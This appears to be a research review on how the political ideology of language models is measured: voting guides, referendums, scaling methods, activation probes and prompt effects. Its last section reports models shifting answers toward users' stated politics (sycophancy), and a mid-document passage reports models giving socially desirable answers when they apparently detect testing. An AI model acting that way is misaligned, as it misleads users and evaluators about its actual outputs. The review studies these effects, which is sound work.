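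*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), since extended to 2026 models, is the newest comparison with American voters. The researchers put 46 policy questions from a survey of 60,000 Americans to 41 models, including recent commercial ones. Every model fell on the Democratic side, and several, including GPT-4o, were more liberal than the average strong Democrat. In the three model families where the researchers compared versions with and without post-training, post-training moved the models left by 1.0 to 3.4 points on a scale where strong Democrats and strong Republicans are about seven points apart. This supports earlier evidence that much of the leaning comes from post-training.

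### Agreement with parties

Germany's Wahl-O-Mat is an online voting guide like those in the Swedish study. Its version for the February 2025 federal election had 38 statements, and each party supplied its own answers. Users can agree, disagree or stay neutral, and can give double weight to statements they care about.

Dormuth, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools*, asked GPT-4o and two DeepSeek models about each Wahl-O-Mat statement five times. On average, the models agreed most with the Greens (79 per cent), the Social Democrats (77) and the Left Party (76). Agreement with the centre-right Christian Democrats and the free-market FDP was between 45 and 48 per cent, and with the right-wing AfD it was 28 per cent. Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025), in *Large Means Left*, also used the Wahl-O-Mat and found that larger models were closer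 to left-leaning parties.

A model's agreement with a party doesn't show that it will recommend that party to users. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, Atkinson and Saproza (2026) gave Gemini the views of German voters, asked it to choose a party for them, and compared its choices with those of a standard model that picks the closest party on the issues each voter cares about. Gemini recommended the AfD about 1.5 times as often as the standard model, and almost never recommended the Left Party. For most voters, its advice would still have improved the match between their views and their party's, especially for those with little formal education or interest in politics. Gemini was not among the models in the Wahl-O-Mat test, so the contrast between that test and these recommendations might partly reflect differences between models.

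The Swiss voting guide Smartvote offers finer answers: yes (100), rather yes (75), rather no (25) and no (0). Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 67 of its questions to 66 models and compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament, using this formula:

Agreement = 100 × (1 − mean of (model's answer − party's answer)² / 100²)

The models generally agreed most with the Social Democrats and Greens, and least with the right-wing Swiss People's Party. The Swedish study, which compared parties with essays instead of questionnaire answers, found no clear preference for any party.

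### Votes on real proposals

Referendums and parliamentary votes show what positions parties took on actual proposals. Barmettler gave recent models the official voters' booklet summary for each of 48 Swiss referendums from 2021 to 2026 and asked for a yes or a no. For the eight models that answered often enough, agreement with a party is the share of referendums on which the model's answer matched the party's recommendation.

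The pattern from Smartvote disappeared. Agreement fell by 37 percentage points with the Social Democrats and by 33 with the Greens, but by only 6 with the centre-right FDP. Five of the eight models now agreed most with Die Mitte, a centrist party. As Barmettler acknowledges, switching from four answer options to two explains some of the fall, but it does not explain why the top party changed.

Some of the shift has little to do with left and right. Grok 4.20 voted yes on only three of the 48 proposals and Mistral Large on eight, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. Left-wing parties recommended change more often, so a model that rejects almost every proposal ends up further from them. The other six models voted yes about half the time, so a general tendency to vote no can't explain their results.

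The models may also have recalled the results of the votes. GPT-5.4 voted with the winning side on 47 of the 48 proposals, and its training data probably covered many of the results. If centrist parties are usually on the winning side, a model that recalled the results would agree with them most, although Barmettler argues that recall would not determine which party a model agrees with. For the models whose release dates Barmettler knew, agreement with the public did not fall significantly on votes held after their release, but there were few such votes.

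A tendency to say yes can make a model look left of centre. In *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025), two large models voted for all but four of 47 proposals when the prompt gave them no identity. They voted most like the Social Democrats and the liberal Renew group, and the paper relates this to the progressive bias that other studies report. But any respondent who says yes to almost everything will resemble the groups that support the most proposals.

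In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) used far more votes, on 2,701 motions from the Netherlands, 10,584 from Norway and 2,480 from Spain. They gave the models only the part of each motion that proposes an action, without the arguments for it. In all three countries, the models agreed most with left-wing parties and least with conservative and far-right ones. The models were older and mostly small, such as Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini.

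The researchers used axes from the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which political scientists rate parties on economic and cultural scales, to map the models. They learned a formula that predicts a party's ratings from its votes, then applied it to the models. In the Netherlands this put the models at about 5 or 6 on the cultural scale, near moderate and mildly traditional parties, while the progressive parties the models had agreed with were at 1 or 2. When the researchers tested the formula by leaving out one party at a time, it recovered at least 81 per cent of the variation in the experts' ratings. This shows that the formula works for parties, which vote in coherent blocs, but it may not work for a model whose votes match the left on one motion and the right on the next.

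A model's position also depends on the politicians or voters it is compared with. Aldahoul and colleagues compared models with members of Congress, using 1,221 votes and dimensions estimated from those votes. The models that had looked strikingly liberal next to American voters mostly fell between the two parties. The questions had also changed, and the prompt now told each model to act as a legislator instead of a voter, but the result still shows why a model can only be called "moderate" relative to a reference group.

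### Missing, neutral and refused answers

A party almost always has a position on a vote, but a model's reply may be a refusal, which researchers have to turn into a number or leave out.

| Study | Reply | What the researchers did | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Santurkar and colleagues | "Refused" | Left it out of the distance and compared refusal rates separately | Similarity describes only the remaining answers |
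| Santurkar and colleagues | A final option such as "Neither" | Placed it at the mean of the other options | Having no preference counts as a middle position |
| Debevc and colleagues | Anything outside the four options | Rescaled the four probabilities to add up to 1 | Refusals disappear |
| Dormuth and colleagues | A refusal | Told the model to act as a human or a voter | The answer may belong to the role |
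| Barmettler, Smartvote | No usable answer | Entered 50, the midpoint | The model partly agrees with every party |
| Barmettler, referendums | No usable answer | Left it out, and excluded Gemini 3.1 Pro | The most reluctant model is missing |
| Chen and colleagues, Spain | An abstention | Entered 0, halfway between for and against | Abstaining counts as half agreement |

If missing answers are entered as the midpoint, a model that answered nothing would appear to agree strongly with every party. On Smartvote, the midpoint of 50 is 50 points from a clear yes or no and 25 from "rather yes" or "rather no". Under Barmettler's formula, a missing answer therefore earns 75 or 94 per cent agreement, whichever side the party takes. Barmettler limited the problem by excluding models that refused more than a quarter of the questions. He also found that entering other values did not change the main result,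 that the models sit to the left of the average member of parliament.

Excluding models also has a drawback, because whether a model refuses can depend on how much text it receives. Gemini refused 98 per cent of the referendum questions when given the short German summary, but only 13 per cent when given the full booklet. A map based on the short version omits Gemini, although many of its users might well get an answer by pasting in more text.

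A "neutral" answer can also be a refusal. When Dormuth and colleagues prompted DeepSeek V3 without assigning it a role, it responded "I am neutral about the statement" and explained that as an AI it could not give personal opinions. Parties sometimes take a neutral position on the Wahl-O-Mat, so software that looked only for the word "neutral" would have recorded DeepSeek's refusal as a political stance.

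### Whether the instruments measure the same thing in a model

Every comparison so far assumes that a test made for people measures the same thing in a model. Psychologists call this measurement invariance. If a scale of economic views has it, a person and a model with equally left-wing views will tend to give the same answers. *Position* (2025), which argues for tests designed for AI, treats invariance as necessary for comparing two populations' scores.

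Some survey questions don't make sense for a model. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) lists ten that researchers have used to place models on a cultural map, including how happy the respondent is, how important God is in their life, and whether they have signed a petition. A model has no past in which it could have signed one. Questions about what a city should do avoid this problem, but the answers can still reflect a habit instead of a view.

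Reversed questions can separate the two. Suppose two models rate a pair of opposite propositions from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), where *F* and *R* are their ratings and 3 is the midpoint:

| | *F*: "The city should cap rents" | *R*: "The city should leave rents to the market" | View: 3 + (*F* − *R*)/2 | Response bias: (*F* + *R*)/2 − 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
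| Model Y | 4 | 4 | 3 | +1 |

Both models agree equally with rent caps in the first column, but only model X supports them. Model Y agrees with whatever it reads.

*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) applied these formulas to 56 models and about 21,000 people who had answered a personality questionnaire. Response bias accounted for 81 to 90 per cent of the variation between models, compared with 9 to 16 per cent between people. Five models gave the same number for every item. Commercial models were less biased than open ones but more biased than the average person. The models' answers looked very consistent on questionnaires with few reversed items, but this consistency disappeared when about half the items were reversed.

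Meyer and colleagues tested personality and attitudes to risk, not politics, and their percentages describe differences between models. If post-training has given all models similar views, most of the remaining differences will be response habits, even if the shared views are real. Smartvote provides some evidence of similar views, since leading models from different companies agreed with one another more than members of the same Swiss party did. Response bias therefore casts more doubt on claims about which models are further left than on claims that models in general lean left.

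The ranking of models can change with the language of the test. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave the Political Compass Test to five models in English, Spanish and French. Changing the language reversed the order in four or five of the ten pairs of models, though the models in some of those pairs had almost the same position. Independent translations produced the same broad pattern, so the official translations weren't the only cause.

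Reversed items don't catch every problem. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) summarises research in which models gave more socially desirable answers as a questionnaire went on, apparently because they detected that they were being tested. A model that gives fair-sounding answers would agree that the city should help the poor and disagree with the opposite statement, and the formulas would count this as a genuine view. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) found that a single dimension accounted for 47 per cent of the differences between 50 models across 45 questionnaires. The questionnaires were designed to measure many traits, so something other than those traits may be driving much of the variation.

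Human surveys don't always meet the standard of invariance either. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, notes that the index it borrows from research on people lacks invariance across countries, and that the index's creator rejects the strict requirement. Requiring strict invariance would also rule out many comparisons between people in different countries, such as Swedes and Egyptians. This is a fair objection to an absolute rule, but the gap between people and models in Meyer and colleagues' results is far larger than a marginal technical failure.

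Another defence is that different instruments agree. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) justifies using the Political Compass Test by citing research in which models leaned the same way on many questionnaires. But questionnaires share a format, so they can share the errors it causes. A more demanding test is whether results carry over to realistic settings, which *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) calls ecological validity. The Swiss models' positions on Smartvote failed this test because they did not predict how the models voted in referendums.

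Researchers can make any fixed scale more informative by adding imaginary respondents who always say yes, always say no, or answer at random. On a map of the Swiss referendums, Grok would be very close to the respondent who always says no, which would make its distance from the Social Democrats look less like a political position.

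## Deriving the dimensions of opinion from data

Questionnaire designers decide in advance what counts as left or right. Researchers can instead look for patterns in the answers. If people who support a charge on cars usually support rent caps too, one number can summarise both answers. Researchers can find that number with a statistical method that uses no information about politics, but they then have to work out what it means.

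### Principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which respondents differ most. Suppose four people answer two propositions on the scale from −2 to +2:

| | Charge cars | Cap rents | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | +2 | +1 | +2.1 | +0.7 |
| Emil | +1 | +2 | +2.1 | −0.7 |
| Farid | −1 | −2 | −2.1 | +0.7 |
| Greta | −2 | −1 | −2.1 | −0.7 |

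The four points lie close to a diagonal line. The first component is a person's position along that line, (charge + rents)/√2, and the second is their position perpendicular to it, (charge − rents)/√2. The answers to each proposition have a variance of 2.5, so the total variance is 5. The first component has a variance of 4.5, so it accounts for 90 per cent of the total. A map with only this component would put Dana and Emil at the same point, although they gave different answers to both propositions.

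The analyst has to name the components, and might call the first one here "left to right". In a city where most supporters of the charge favor free markets and oppose rent caps, the first component would be the difference between the two answers and would need another name.

Real answers fit a single dimension much less neatly. In Aldahoul and colleagues' comparison of models with American voters, the first component explained 32 per cent of the variation, so it misses about two-thirds of the differences between respondents. Some of these differences appear in the answers on single issues. For example, Mistral Large was liberal on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative on policing.

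The same study measures how inconsistent each respondent is by scoring conservative answers +1 and liberal answers −1 and taking the variance. Models averaged 0.60, and the median voter scored 0.79. But this variance equals 1 minus the square of the mean, so it measures only how lopsided the answers are. A score of 0.60 corresponds to about 82 per cent of answers on one side, and 0.79 to about 73 per cent. Two-option questions also can't distinguish a respondent with moderate views from one with strong views in both directions.

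### The ideal point model

Political scientists usually analyse yes-or-no votes with a model of how a voter chooses. *The Statistical Analysis of Roll Call Data* (Clinton, Jackman and Rivers, 2004) describes the standard version, in which each legislator has a most preferred policy, called an ideal point, and likes other policies less the further they are from it.

Suppose that on some dimension the charge on cars is at 1 and having no charge is at 0. If dislike grows with the square of the distance, a respondent at position θ prefers the charge by this amount:

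(θ − 0)² − (θ − 1)² = 2θ − 1 = 2(θ − 0.5)

A respondent at 0.5 is indifferent. Real choices also contain some randomness, so the model turns the preference into a probability with the logistic function, logistic(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)):

P(agree) = logistic(*a*(θ − *b*))

- θ is the respondent's ideal point.
- *b* is the position at which a respondent is equally likely to agree or disagree, halfway between the two policies.
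- *a* is the proposition's discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates respondents on either side of *b*.

With *a* = 2 and *b* = 0.5, as in the example, a respondent at −0.5 agrees about 12 per cent of the time, one at 0.5 agrees half the time, and one at 1.5 agrees about 88 per cent of the time. If *a* were 0, everyone would agree half the time, and answers to the proposition could not be used to estimate their positions. If *a* were negative, respondents at the low end would agree more often than those at the high end.

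The formula comes from educational testing, where θ is a student's ability and *b* is the difficulty of a question. Software estimates θ for every respondent, and *a* and *b* for every proposition, from the answers alone. Patterns of agreement among respondents therefore determine the weights that a questionnaire's designers would otherwise choose. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) fits this model to language models' answers, along with an extension for questions with several ordered answer options.

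The model assumes agreement rises or falls steadily along the dimension. Protest votes break this assumption. Someone who wants a charge of 30 euros may vote against a charge of nine euros, along with people who want no charge. *ℓ₀-Regularized Item Response Theory Model for Robust Ideal Point Estimation* (2025) finds that a conventional method makes Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and three other very progressive members of the US House look only moderately liberal. The same could happen to a language model that rejects a policy for not going far enough.

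### Arbitrary directions and too few respondents

The answers can't determine where zero is, how long one unit is, or which end of the scale is left. *Practical Issues in Implementing and Understanding Bayesian Ideal Point Estimation* (Bafumi, Gelman and colleagues, 2005) treats these as three separate problems. The table shows all three problems for the respondent at −0.5.

| Version | θ | *a* | *b* | *a*(θ − *b*) |
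|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | −2 |
| Everything moved by 10 | 9.5 | 2 | 10.5 | −2 |
| Positions doubled | −1 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Direction reversed | 0.5 | −2 | −0.5 | −2 |

All four versions predict 12 per cent agreement, so more data cannot distinguish between them, and researchers have to add outside information. Clinton and colleagues suggest fixing two senators, for example the liberal Kennedy at −1 and the conservative Helms at +1, which solves all three problems. A map with two dimensions needs three fixed legislators. Bafumi and colleagues warn against using a centrist to decide which end is which, because the data may put a centrist on either side of zero. Potthoff (2018) points out in *Estimating Ideal Points from Roll-Call Data* that with two or more dimensions the choices are arbitrary but still affect the results.

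Fixing two points would not make a map of only a few language models reliable. A one-dimensional statistical model has one unknown for each respondent and two for each proposition. For 100 senators and 534 roll calls, that is 1,168 unknowns and up to 53,400 individual votes, or about 46 votes per unknown. For five language models and 60 propositions, it is 125 unknowns and 300 answers, or 2.4 per unknown. Propositions on which all five models agree also don't help distinguish them. If the models differ mainly in how readily they say yes, the first dimension will measure that tendency rather than political opinion, even with two of them fixed at −1 and +1.

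Adding people with known politics helps if there are enough of them. The comparison with American voters included 60,000 people and 41 models, so the people almost entirely determined the dimension. But when Aldahoul and colleagues compared models with US Supreme Court justices, their data contained 40 models and only 16 justices. They anchored the conservative end with Antonin Scalia and the liberal end with Ruth Bader Ginsburg, but differences between the models could still have shaped the dimension.

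In that comparison, Llama 3.2 1B ranked among the most liberal respondents, more liberal than Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson. It was also the smallest model, and the only one whose answers often changed when the researchers shuffled the options. Its position may therefore reflect erratic answers more than liberal ones. Researchers could check this by estimating *a* and *b* from the justices alone before placing the models.

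### A map from descriptions of political figures

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, built a map from implied stances. They used 19 models, all since superseded, and 3,991 people of political relevance, in up to six languages:

1. They asked a model to describe a person, as in "Tell me about Edward Snowden", without mentioning opinions.
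2. In a new conversation, they showed the same model its description and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, from very negative to very positive.
3. They gave each person tags, such as support for or opposition to the European Union, and averaged the ratings for each of 61 tags.
4. They applied PCA to these averages, treating each combination of model and language as a separate respondent.

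The first component explained 54.7 per cent of the variation, and the researchers interpret it as running from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism. The second explained 11.3 per cent, and they interpret it as running from criticism of China to support for a multipolar, free-market world. Answers in English, French and Spanish were on the progressive side. Jais and Silma, two models made mainly for Arabic, were at the conservative extreme. Among American models, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok were furthest apart.

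Asking a model who someone is resembles ordinary use much more than giving it a questionnaire does, and the method allowed dimensions other than left and right to appear. But each model rated its own descriptions, so two models that wrote the same text about Snowden would be placed at different points on the map if one rated it neutral and the other rated it positive. Having the same panel rate every description would remove this difference.

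The effect of a tag is also hard to separate from the other traits of the people who carry it. A model may describe opponents of the European Union harshly because many of those on the list are also authoritarian. Although the title attributes the differences to the models' creators, the study did not investigate what caused them. A company's location is correlated with its training data, its main language and its customers, any of which could explain the differences.

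### A map from pairwise choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave models two outcomes at a time and asked which they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question in both orders and fitted a utility to every outcome, a number that is higher the more often a model chooses it. In their formula, each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ²:

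P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ*ₓ* − μ*ᵧ*) / √(σ*ₓ*² + σ*ᵧ*²))

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If the charge on cars has an average utility of 1 and rent caps have an average utility of 0.4, each with a variance of 0.5, the model chooses the charge with probability Φ(0.6), or about 73 per cent.

A single ranking fitted the larger models' choices well. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, such as preferring the charge to rent caps, rent caps to free buses, and free buses to the charge. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) applies the same method to preferences about education.

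For the political map, Mazeika and colleagues estimated language models' utilities for 150 American policy proposals and had Llama 3.3 70B simulate the choices of more than 30 politicians and party averages. They then ran principal component analysis (PCA) on all the utilities together. The first component separated left from right, and most of the language models formed a tight cluster, which the researchers consider consistent with earlier reports of left-leaning output. They caution that the axes have no predefined meaning.

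Utilities are relative, since adding 5 to every μ leaves every probability the same. A model that would welcome all 150 policies and one that would regret them all can therefore have the same utilities. The map compares how respondents rank the proposals, so a model near a politician doesn't necessarily support what that politician supports.

The politicians' positions on the map also come from a language model's impressions of them. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026), in *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, show how much such impressions can differ from real people. They had models simulate 1,991 Chileans, 843 French people and 434 Brazilians, and compared the simulated policy choices with the real ones. After they aligned the maps of real and simulated choices by the positions of the proposals, the simulated people's positions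 had only 0.4 to 10.5 per cent of the variance of the real people's positions in the main comparisons.

Some simulated populations divided clearly into left and right, but only because the prompt stated where each person stood on a numbered scale. Without that information, simulated Chileans' choices predicted their politics no better than always guessing the larger group. Labelling the ends of the scale "extreme left" and "extreme right" changed the correlation between how proposals divided real and simulated Chileans from −0.44 to +0.41, as if one model had reversed the unlabelled scale.

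Llama probably has much more information about a famous senator than about an anonymous Chilean, so its simulations of politicians may be more accurate. Comparing them with the politicians' recorded votes or public statements on the same proposals would show how accurate they are.

### From word counts to embeddings

Political scientists were making maps from text long before chatbots existed. Michael Laver, Kenneth Benoit and John Garry introduced Wordscores in 2003. It starts with reference texts whose positions are known, such as a speech for the charge at +1 and one against it at −1. Suppose "tax" makes up 1 per cent of the words in the first speech and 3 per cent in the second. A reader who comes across "tax" would then have a 25 per cent chance of reading the first speech, so the word's score is:

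0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × (−1) = −0.5

If the method scores "air" at +0.6 and "tax" at −0.5, a new text that contains "air" twice, "tax" once and no other scored words is at (0.6 + 0.6 − 0.5)/3 ≈ +0.23. The method would count "The charge has done nothing for the air" as support, even though the sentence criticizes the charge.

Wordfish, which Jonathan Slapin and Sven-Oliver Proksch published in 2008, needs no reference texts. It predicts how often text *i* uses word *j*:

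Expected count = exp(α*ᵢ* + ψ*ⱼ* + β*ⱼ*θ*ᵢ*)

Here α accounts for the length of the text and ψ for how common the word is. The position of the text is θ, and β measures how strongly the word is associated with one end of the dimension. The model closely resembles the ideal point model, with words in place of propositions, and the direction and scale of its dimension are just as arbitrary.

Both methods work best when texts differ in vocabulary mainly because their authors disagree. Party manifestos come fairly close to this, since they belong to one genre and cover similar subjects. The texts in a test of chatbots may include essays, press releases and raps. The dimension Wordfish extracts would then probably separate the raps from everything else, because their vocabulary differs most, and a researcher could mistake that dimension for a political one.

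Embeddings capture similarities in meaning that word counts miss, but they also capture topic and style. Clustering them might put all the texts about shops in one group and all the texts about air quality in another. If texts about shops tend to oppose the charge, the groups will look like opponents and supporters of the charge, and a text arguing that shops have gained from it will be wrongly placed with the opponents.

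A simple test uses four texts: a rap for the charge, a rap against it, and a press release on each side. On a map of opinions, the two texts supporting the charge should be closer to each other than the two raps are. If the raps are closer, the map mostly shows genre.

### Clustering Reddit comments by their scores

In *Orchestrating Large Language Models to Construct Interpretable Opinion Spaces*, Drumm and Poon (2026) avoid part of this problem by grouping texts according to scored features instead of embeddings. They collected Reddit comments about American tariffs and had Gemini 3 Flash score 3,000 of them on about 40 features, including ideology, moral values, style and arguments about tariffs.

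To compare comments, they used the Gower distance, which can combine numbers and categories. For a numerical feature, it divides the difference by the feature's range. For a category, it counts 0 if the two comments match and 1 if they don't. The distance is the average over all features. Suppose two comments score −1 and 0 for support on a scale from −1 to 1, both mention prices, and have different tones:

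(0.5 + 0 + 1) / 3 = 0.5

K-medoids then grouped the comments by choosing a set number of real comments as centres and assigning every other comment to the nearest one. It looks for centres that keep the distances between comments and their centres small. Five groups scored best on two standard measures of how well clusters are separated. UMAP reduced the roughly 40 features to a two-dimensional plot, and Gemini 3 Pro suggested names for the groups and axes.

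| Group | Share | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt Policy Opponents | 41.5% | Dismissive opposition without specific reasons |
| Skeptical Observers | 35.9% | Neutral or ambivalent, tired of politics |
| Trade War Realists | 10.4% | Opposition because of foreign retaliation |
| Consumer Price Critics | 9.4% | Opposition because of the cost of living |
| Nationalist Proponents | 2.8% | Support for the sake of economic sovereignty |

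Three of the five groups oppose tariffs but differ in their reasons and in how they express them, so the distance between these groups doesn't measure disagreement about the policy. The horizontal axis runs from vague reactions to concrete consequences, which is closer to a difference in style. These dimensions are useful for studying how people argue, but a chatbot whose comments fell between two groups of opponents would not be moderate on tariffs.

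The validation covers only the scores. Gemini disagreed with a human annotator in fewer than 9.7 per cent of cases, while two human annotators disagreed with each other in about 10.3 per cent. The low rate may be less impressive than it looks, because most comments probably lack most of the 40 features, and it is easy to agree that a feature is absent, for example that a short insult contains no argument about supply chains. Gemini also sometimes attributed features of the original post's topic to the comment, which is another way a topic can be mistaken for an opinion.

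The agreement figures don't show that the five groups are real, that another sample or set of features would produce them again, or that the names fit. To test the names, people could sort unlabeled comments into the five groups. Drumm and Poon generated new comments in the style of each group and report that these were hard to tell from real ones in early tests. A systematic evaluation is still under way, but even convincing imitations would not validate the axes.

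### Dimensions inside a model

The maps described so far are based on what models write or choose. Researchers can also look for political dimensions in a model's activations, the large sets of numbers it computes as it processes text. They usually do this with a linear probe, a formula that predicts some quantity from a weighted sum of activations.

For *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) prompted three small models to write a statement by each of 552 American politicians, nearly all of them members of Congress. They recorded the activations of the attention heads, the components that gather information from earlier words. Llama 2 7B has 1,024 attention heads. For each head, they fitted a probe to half of the politicians and used it to predict the other half's positions on DW-NOMINATE, a standard scale estimated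 from votes in Congress.

Predictions from the best heads had rank correlations of about 0.85 with the real scores, where 1 means the two orders are identical. More flexible, non-linear probes did about equally well, while probes trained on shuffled scores reached about 0.15. Without further training, the original probes also predicted how far left or right 400 news outlets were, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.80.

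Much of this correlation could come from telling two sides apart. If half the politicians belong to each party and the parties don't overlap, a probe that identified each politician's party but ordered the members of each party at random would have a rank correlation of 0.75. The best heads did better, so they also contain some information about differences within parties. For the news outlets, a reliable division into left and right halves would be nearly enough to explain the results. Correlations within each party, or within each half of the outlets, would be a better test of whether the dimension is gradual.

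The researchers then changed the activations along the probes' directions while the models wrote about subjects such as immigration and gun control. The texts became more liberal or more conservative as intended, and the size of the change correlated with their slant at 0.61 for Llama 2 and just under 0.4 for the other two models. The activations therefore influence the text as well as containing information about politicians. Very large changes made the text incoherent.

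Later work extends this approach. In *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Zhang tests whether the same kind of steering affects other political tasks, such as detecting bias. Nourji (2026) applies the probes to the European Parliament. This matters because Kim and colleagues warn that a single line may not suit less polarised countries well.

### Representing a dimension without holding a position on it

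To imitate both Kamala Harris and Rand Paul, a model needs some way to distinguish their politics. A political scientist can also place both on a scale, but that ability doesn't reveal how the political scientist votes.

An essay about abortion in the study by Kim and colleagues illustrates the difference. The probe's reading moved towards the liberal end as Mistral 7B summarised the case for abortion rights, and towards the conservative end as it summarised the case against. The readings followed the views the essay was describing, so they can't be taken as changes in the model's own position from one sentence to the next.

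Averaging the probe's readings across many policy issues doesn't solve the problem. The average suggested a possible conservative skew in Mistral, but when the researchers asked the model for statements beginning "I believe that", without steering, GPT-4o rated the texts as liberal on average. The two results come from different prompts, and the probe's zero is based on members of Congress, so it may not be the neutral point for an essay.

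In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) tested whether a model's activations connect the political dimension with approval. For 9,493 common words, they measured how far each word's activations pointed from liberal to conservative and from bad to good. In Llama 3.1 8B without special instructions, the two measures were unrelated (correlation 0.02). Liberal words tended to point towards "good" when the prompt said to respond as a liberal Democrat (correlation 0.75), as did conservative words under a conservative Republican persona (0.79). The model represented the political dimension in all three cases, but which end, if either, it associated with "good" depended on the prompt.

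The figure of 0.02 describes single words, so it doesn't show that the model is neutral. Without a persona, the same model tended to endorse liberal positions on controversial statements and to dispute conservative ones. Probes trained to recognise morally acceptable actions also classified as acceptable nearly all the actions that liberals were expected to endorse. For actions associated with conservatives, the median probability of "acceptable" was 3 to 21 per cent under the liberal persona and 67 to 97 per cent under the conservative one, depending on the probe. A measurement taken under one persona may therefore not apply under another.

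A probe comes closer to measuring a model's position when it predicts the model's own choices. Mazeika and colleagues trained probes on utilities fitted to models' pairwise choices, and in larger models the probes predicted those choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. But the probes were trained on forced choices, so their predictions don't establish whether the same preferences would appear in an essay or a summary. To find out, researchers would have to compare the predictions with texts the model wrote without being asked to choose.

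## How the user's wording and identity shift the stance

A driver might ask a chatbot whether the "driver tax" is fair, while a cyclist asks about the "clean air charge". Both mean the same charge of nine euros a day, but each name suggests what the user thinks of it. If a model shifts its answers toward the view the user seems to hold, its stance on the charge covers a region of opinion space instead of a single point.

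A model's answers to a single prompt form a cloud of points in the opinion space, and rewording the prompt can move the whole cloud. Some of these shifts have no clear reason. For example, GPT-3.5 reversed some of its answers after a trivial rewording. A hint about the user's politics is more worrying if it moves the answers towards the user's side. Researchers often call this sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear.

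### Loaded terms and loaded questions

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues built a test called POLI-SHIFT to measure such movement. They put questions on ten topics to ten models, covering the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Some topics applied to only one or two of the countries, which left 23 combinations of topic and country. For comparison, the models also answered questions from national election surveys, which avoid partisan wording. The researchers varied three things:

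| What changed | One side | The other side |
|---|---|---|
| Contested terms | "Russia's unprovoked invasion" | "Russia's special military operation" |
| Premise | Immigrants pay more in taxes than they receive in benefits | Immigration lowers wages and takes jobs from American workers |
| User's biography | The user is liberal | The user is conservative |

For terms and premises, the models answered both by choosing a point on a five-point agreement scale and by writing a text of at most 50 words. Each answer was scored from 1 to 5, with higher scores for the "pro" side, which is mostly the one liberals favour. Across all models and both formats, the average score was 0.74 points higher under pro wording than under anti wording for terms, and 1.14 points higher for premises.

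The table breaks these averages down. Closed models are those that people can use only through the developer's service.

| Models | Terms, multiple choice | Terms, text | Premises, multiple choice | Premises, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven open-weight | 1.10 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 1.68 |
| Three closed | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.66 | 1.22 |

Terms had a larger effect in multiple choice than in text for nine of the ten models, while premises had a larger effect in text for eight. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues had predicted that both would have larger effects in text.

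Changing only the terms sometimes reversed a model's position. Among open-weight models, this happened in 24.0 per cent of multiple-choice pairs and 9.8 per cent of text pairs, or 16.9 per cent overall. The overall rate for closed models was 4.2 per cent, but these models differed widely in multiple choice, where GPT-6 Luna reversed its position on 20.9 per cent of pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so on less than 1 per cent. Random variation is unlikely to explain the reversals, at least in the texts, because at most 1 per cent of text pairs reversed in the direction opposite to the hint.

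The terms in a pair are not exact synonyms. "Unprovoked" includes a claim about who started the war, so a model that answers the two versions differently may be responding partly to that claim. The effect of terms varied by topic, from 1.10 points on Gaza to 0.28 on immigration, but it was nearly the same in all three countries.

The premise results need more caution, as the researchers themselves stress. The two premises in a pair are separate statements, not one sentence with a few words changed. In multiple choice, the open-weight models gave the pro statements an average agreement of 4.29 and the anti statements 2.47. Reversing the second score to put both on the same scale gives:

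4.29 − (6 − 2.47) = 0.76

A model with fixed views could produce this gap if it were more certain that immigrants pay their way than that they don't lower wages. A tendency to agree with any statement could also produce it, by raising both averages. The models agreed with both sets of statements in about a fifth of the combinations of topic and country, and these cases account for 38 per cent of the gap.

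In the text format, the premise was part of the question, as in "How does immigration depress wages and take jobs from American workers?" A model that answers by listing some ways will produce text that reads as opposition to immigration, and a 50-word limit leaves little room to dispute the premise as well. The large effect in text therefore partly measures how often models accept the assumptions in a question. That is useful to know, since people do ask such questions, but it doesn't show that the model would change its position on immigration policy.

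### When users say who they are

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues put a short biography of the user before the survey question and left the question itself unchanged. They combined different ideologies, races, genders, ages and levels of education into 2,700 profiles. The models gave only multiple-choice answers.

Stated ideology had by far the largest effect. The gap between answers to liberal and conservative users ranged from 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B. Ideology explained 10 to 37 per cent of the variation left after accounting for the other characteristics, while no other characteristic explained more than 2 per cent on the same measure. The models therefore responded much more to users' stated politics than to characteristics from which they might have inferred those politics.

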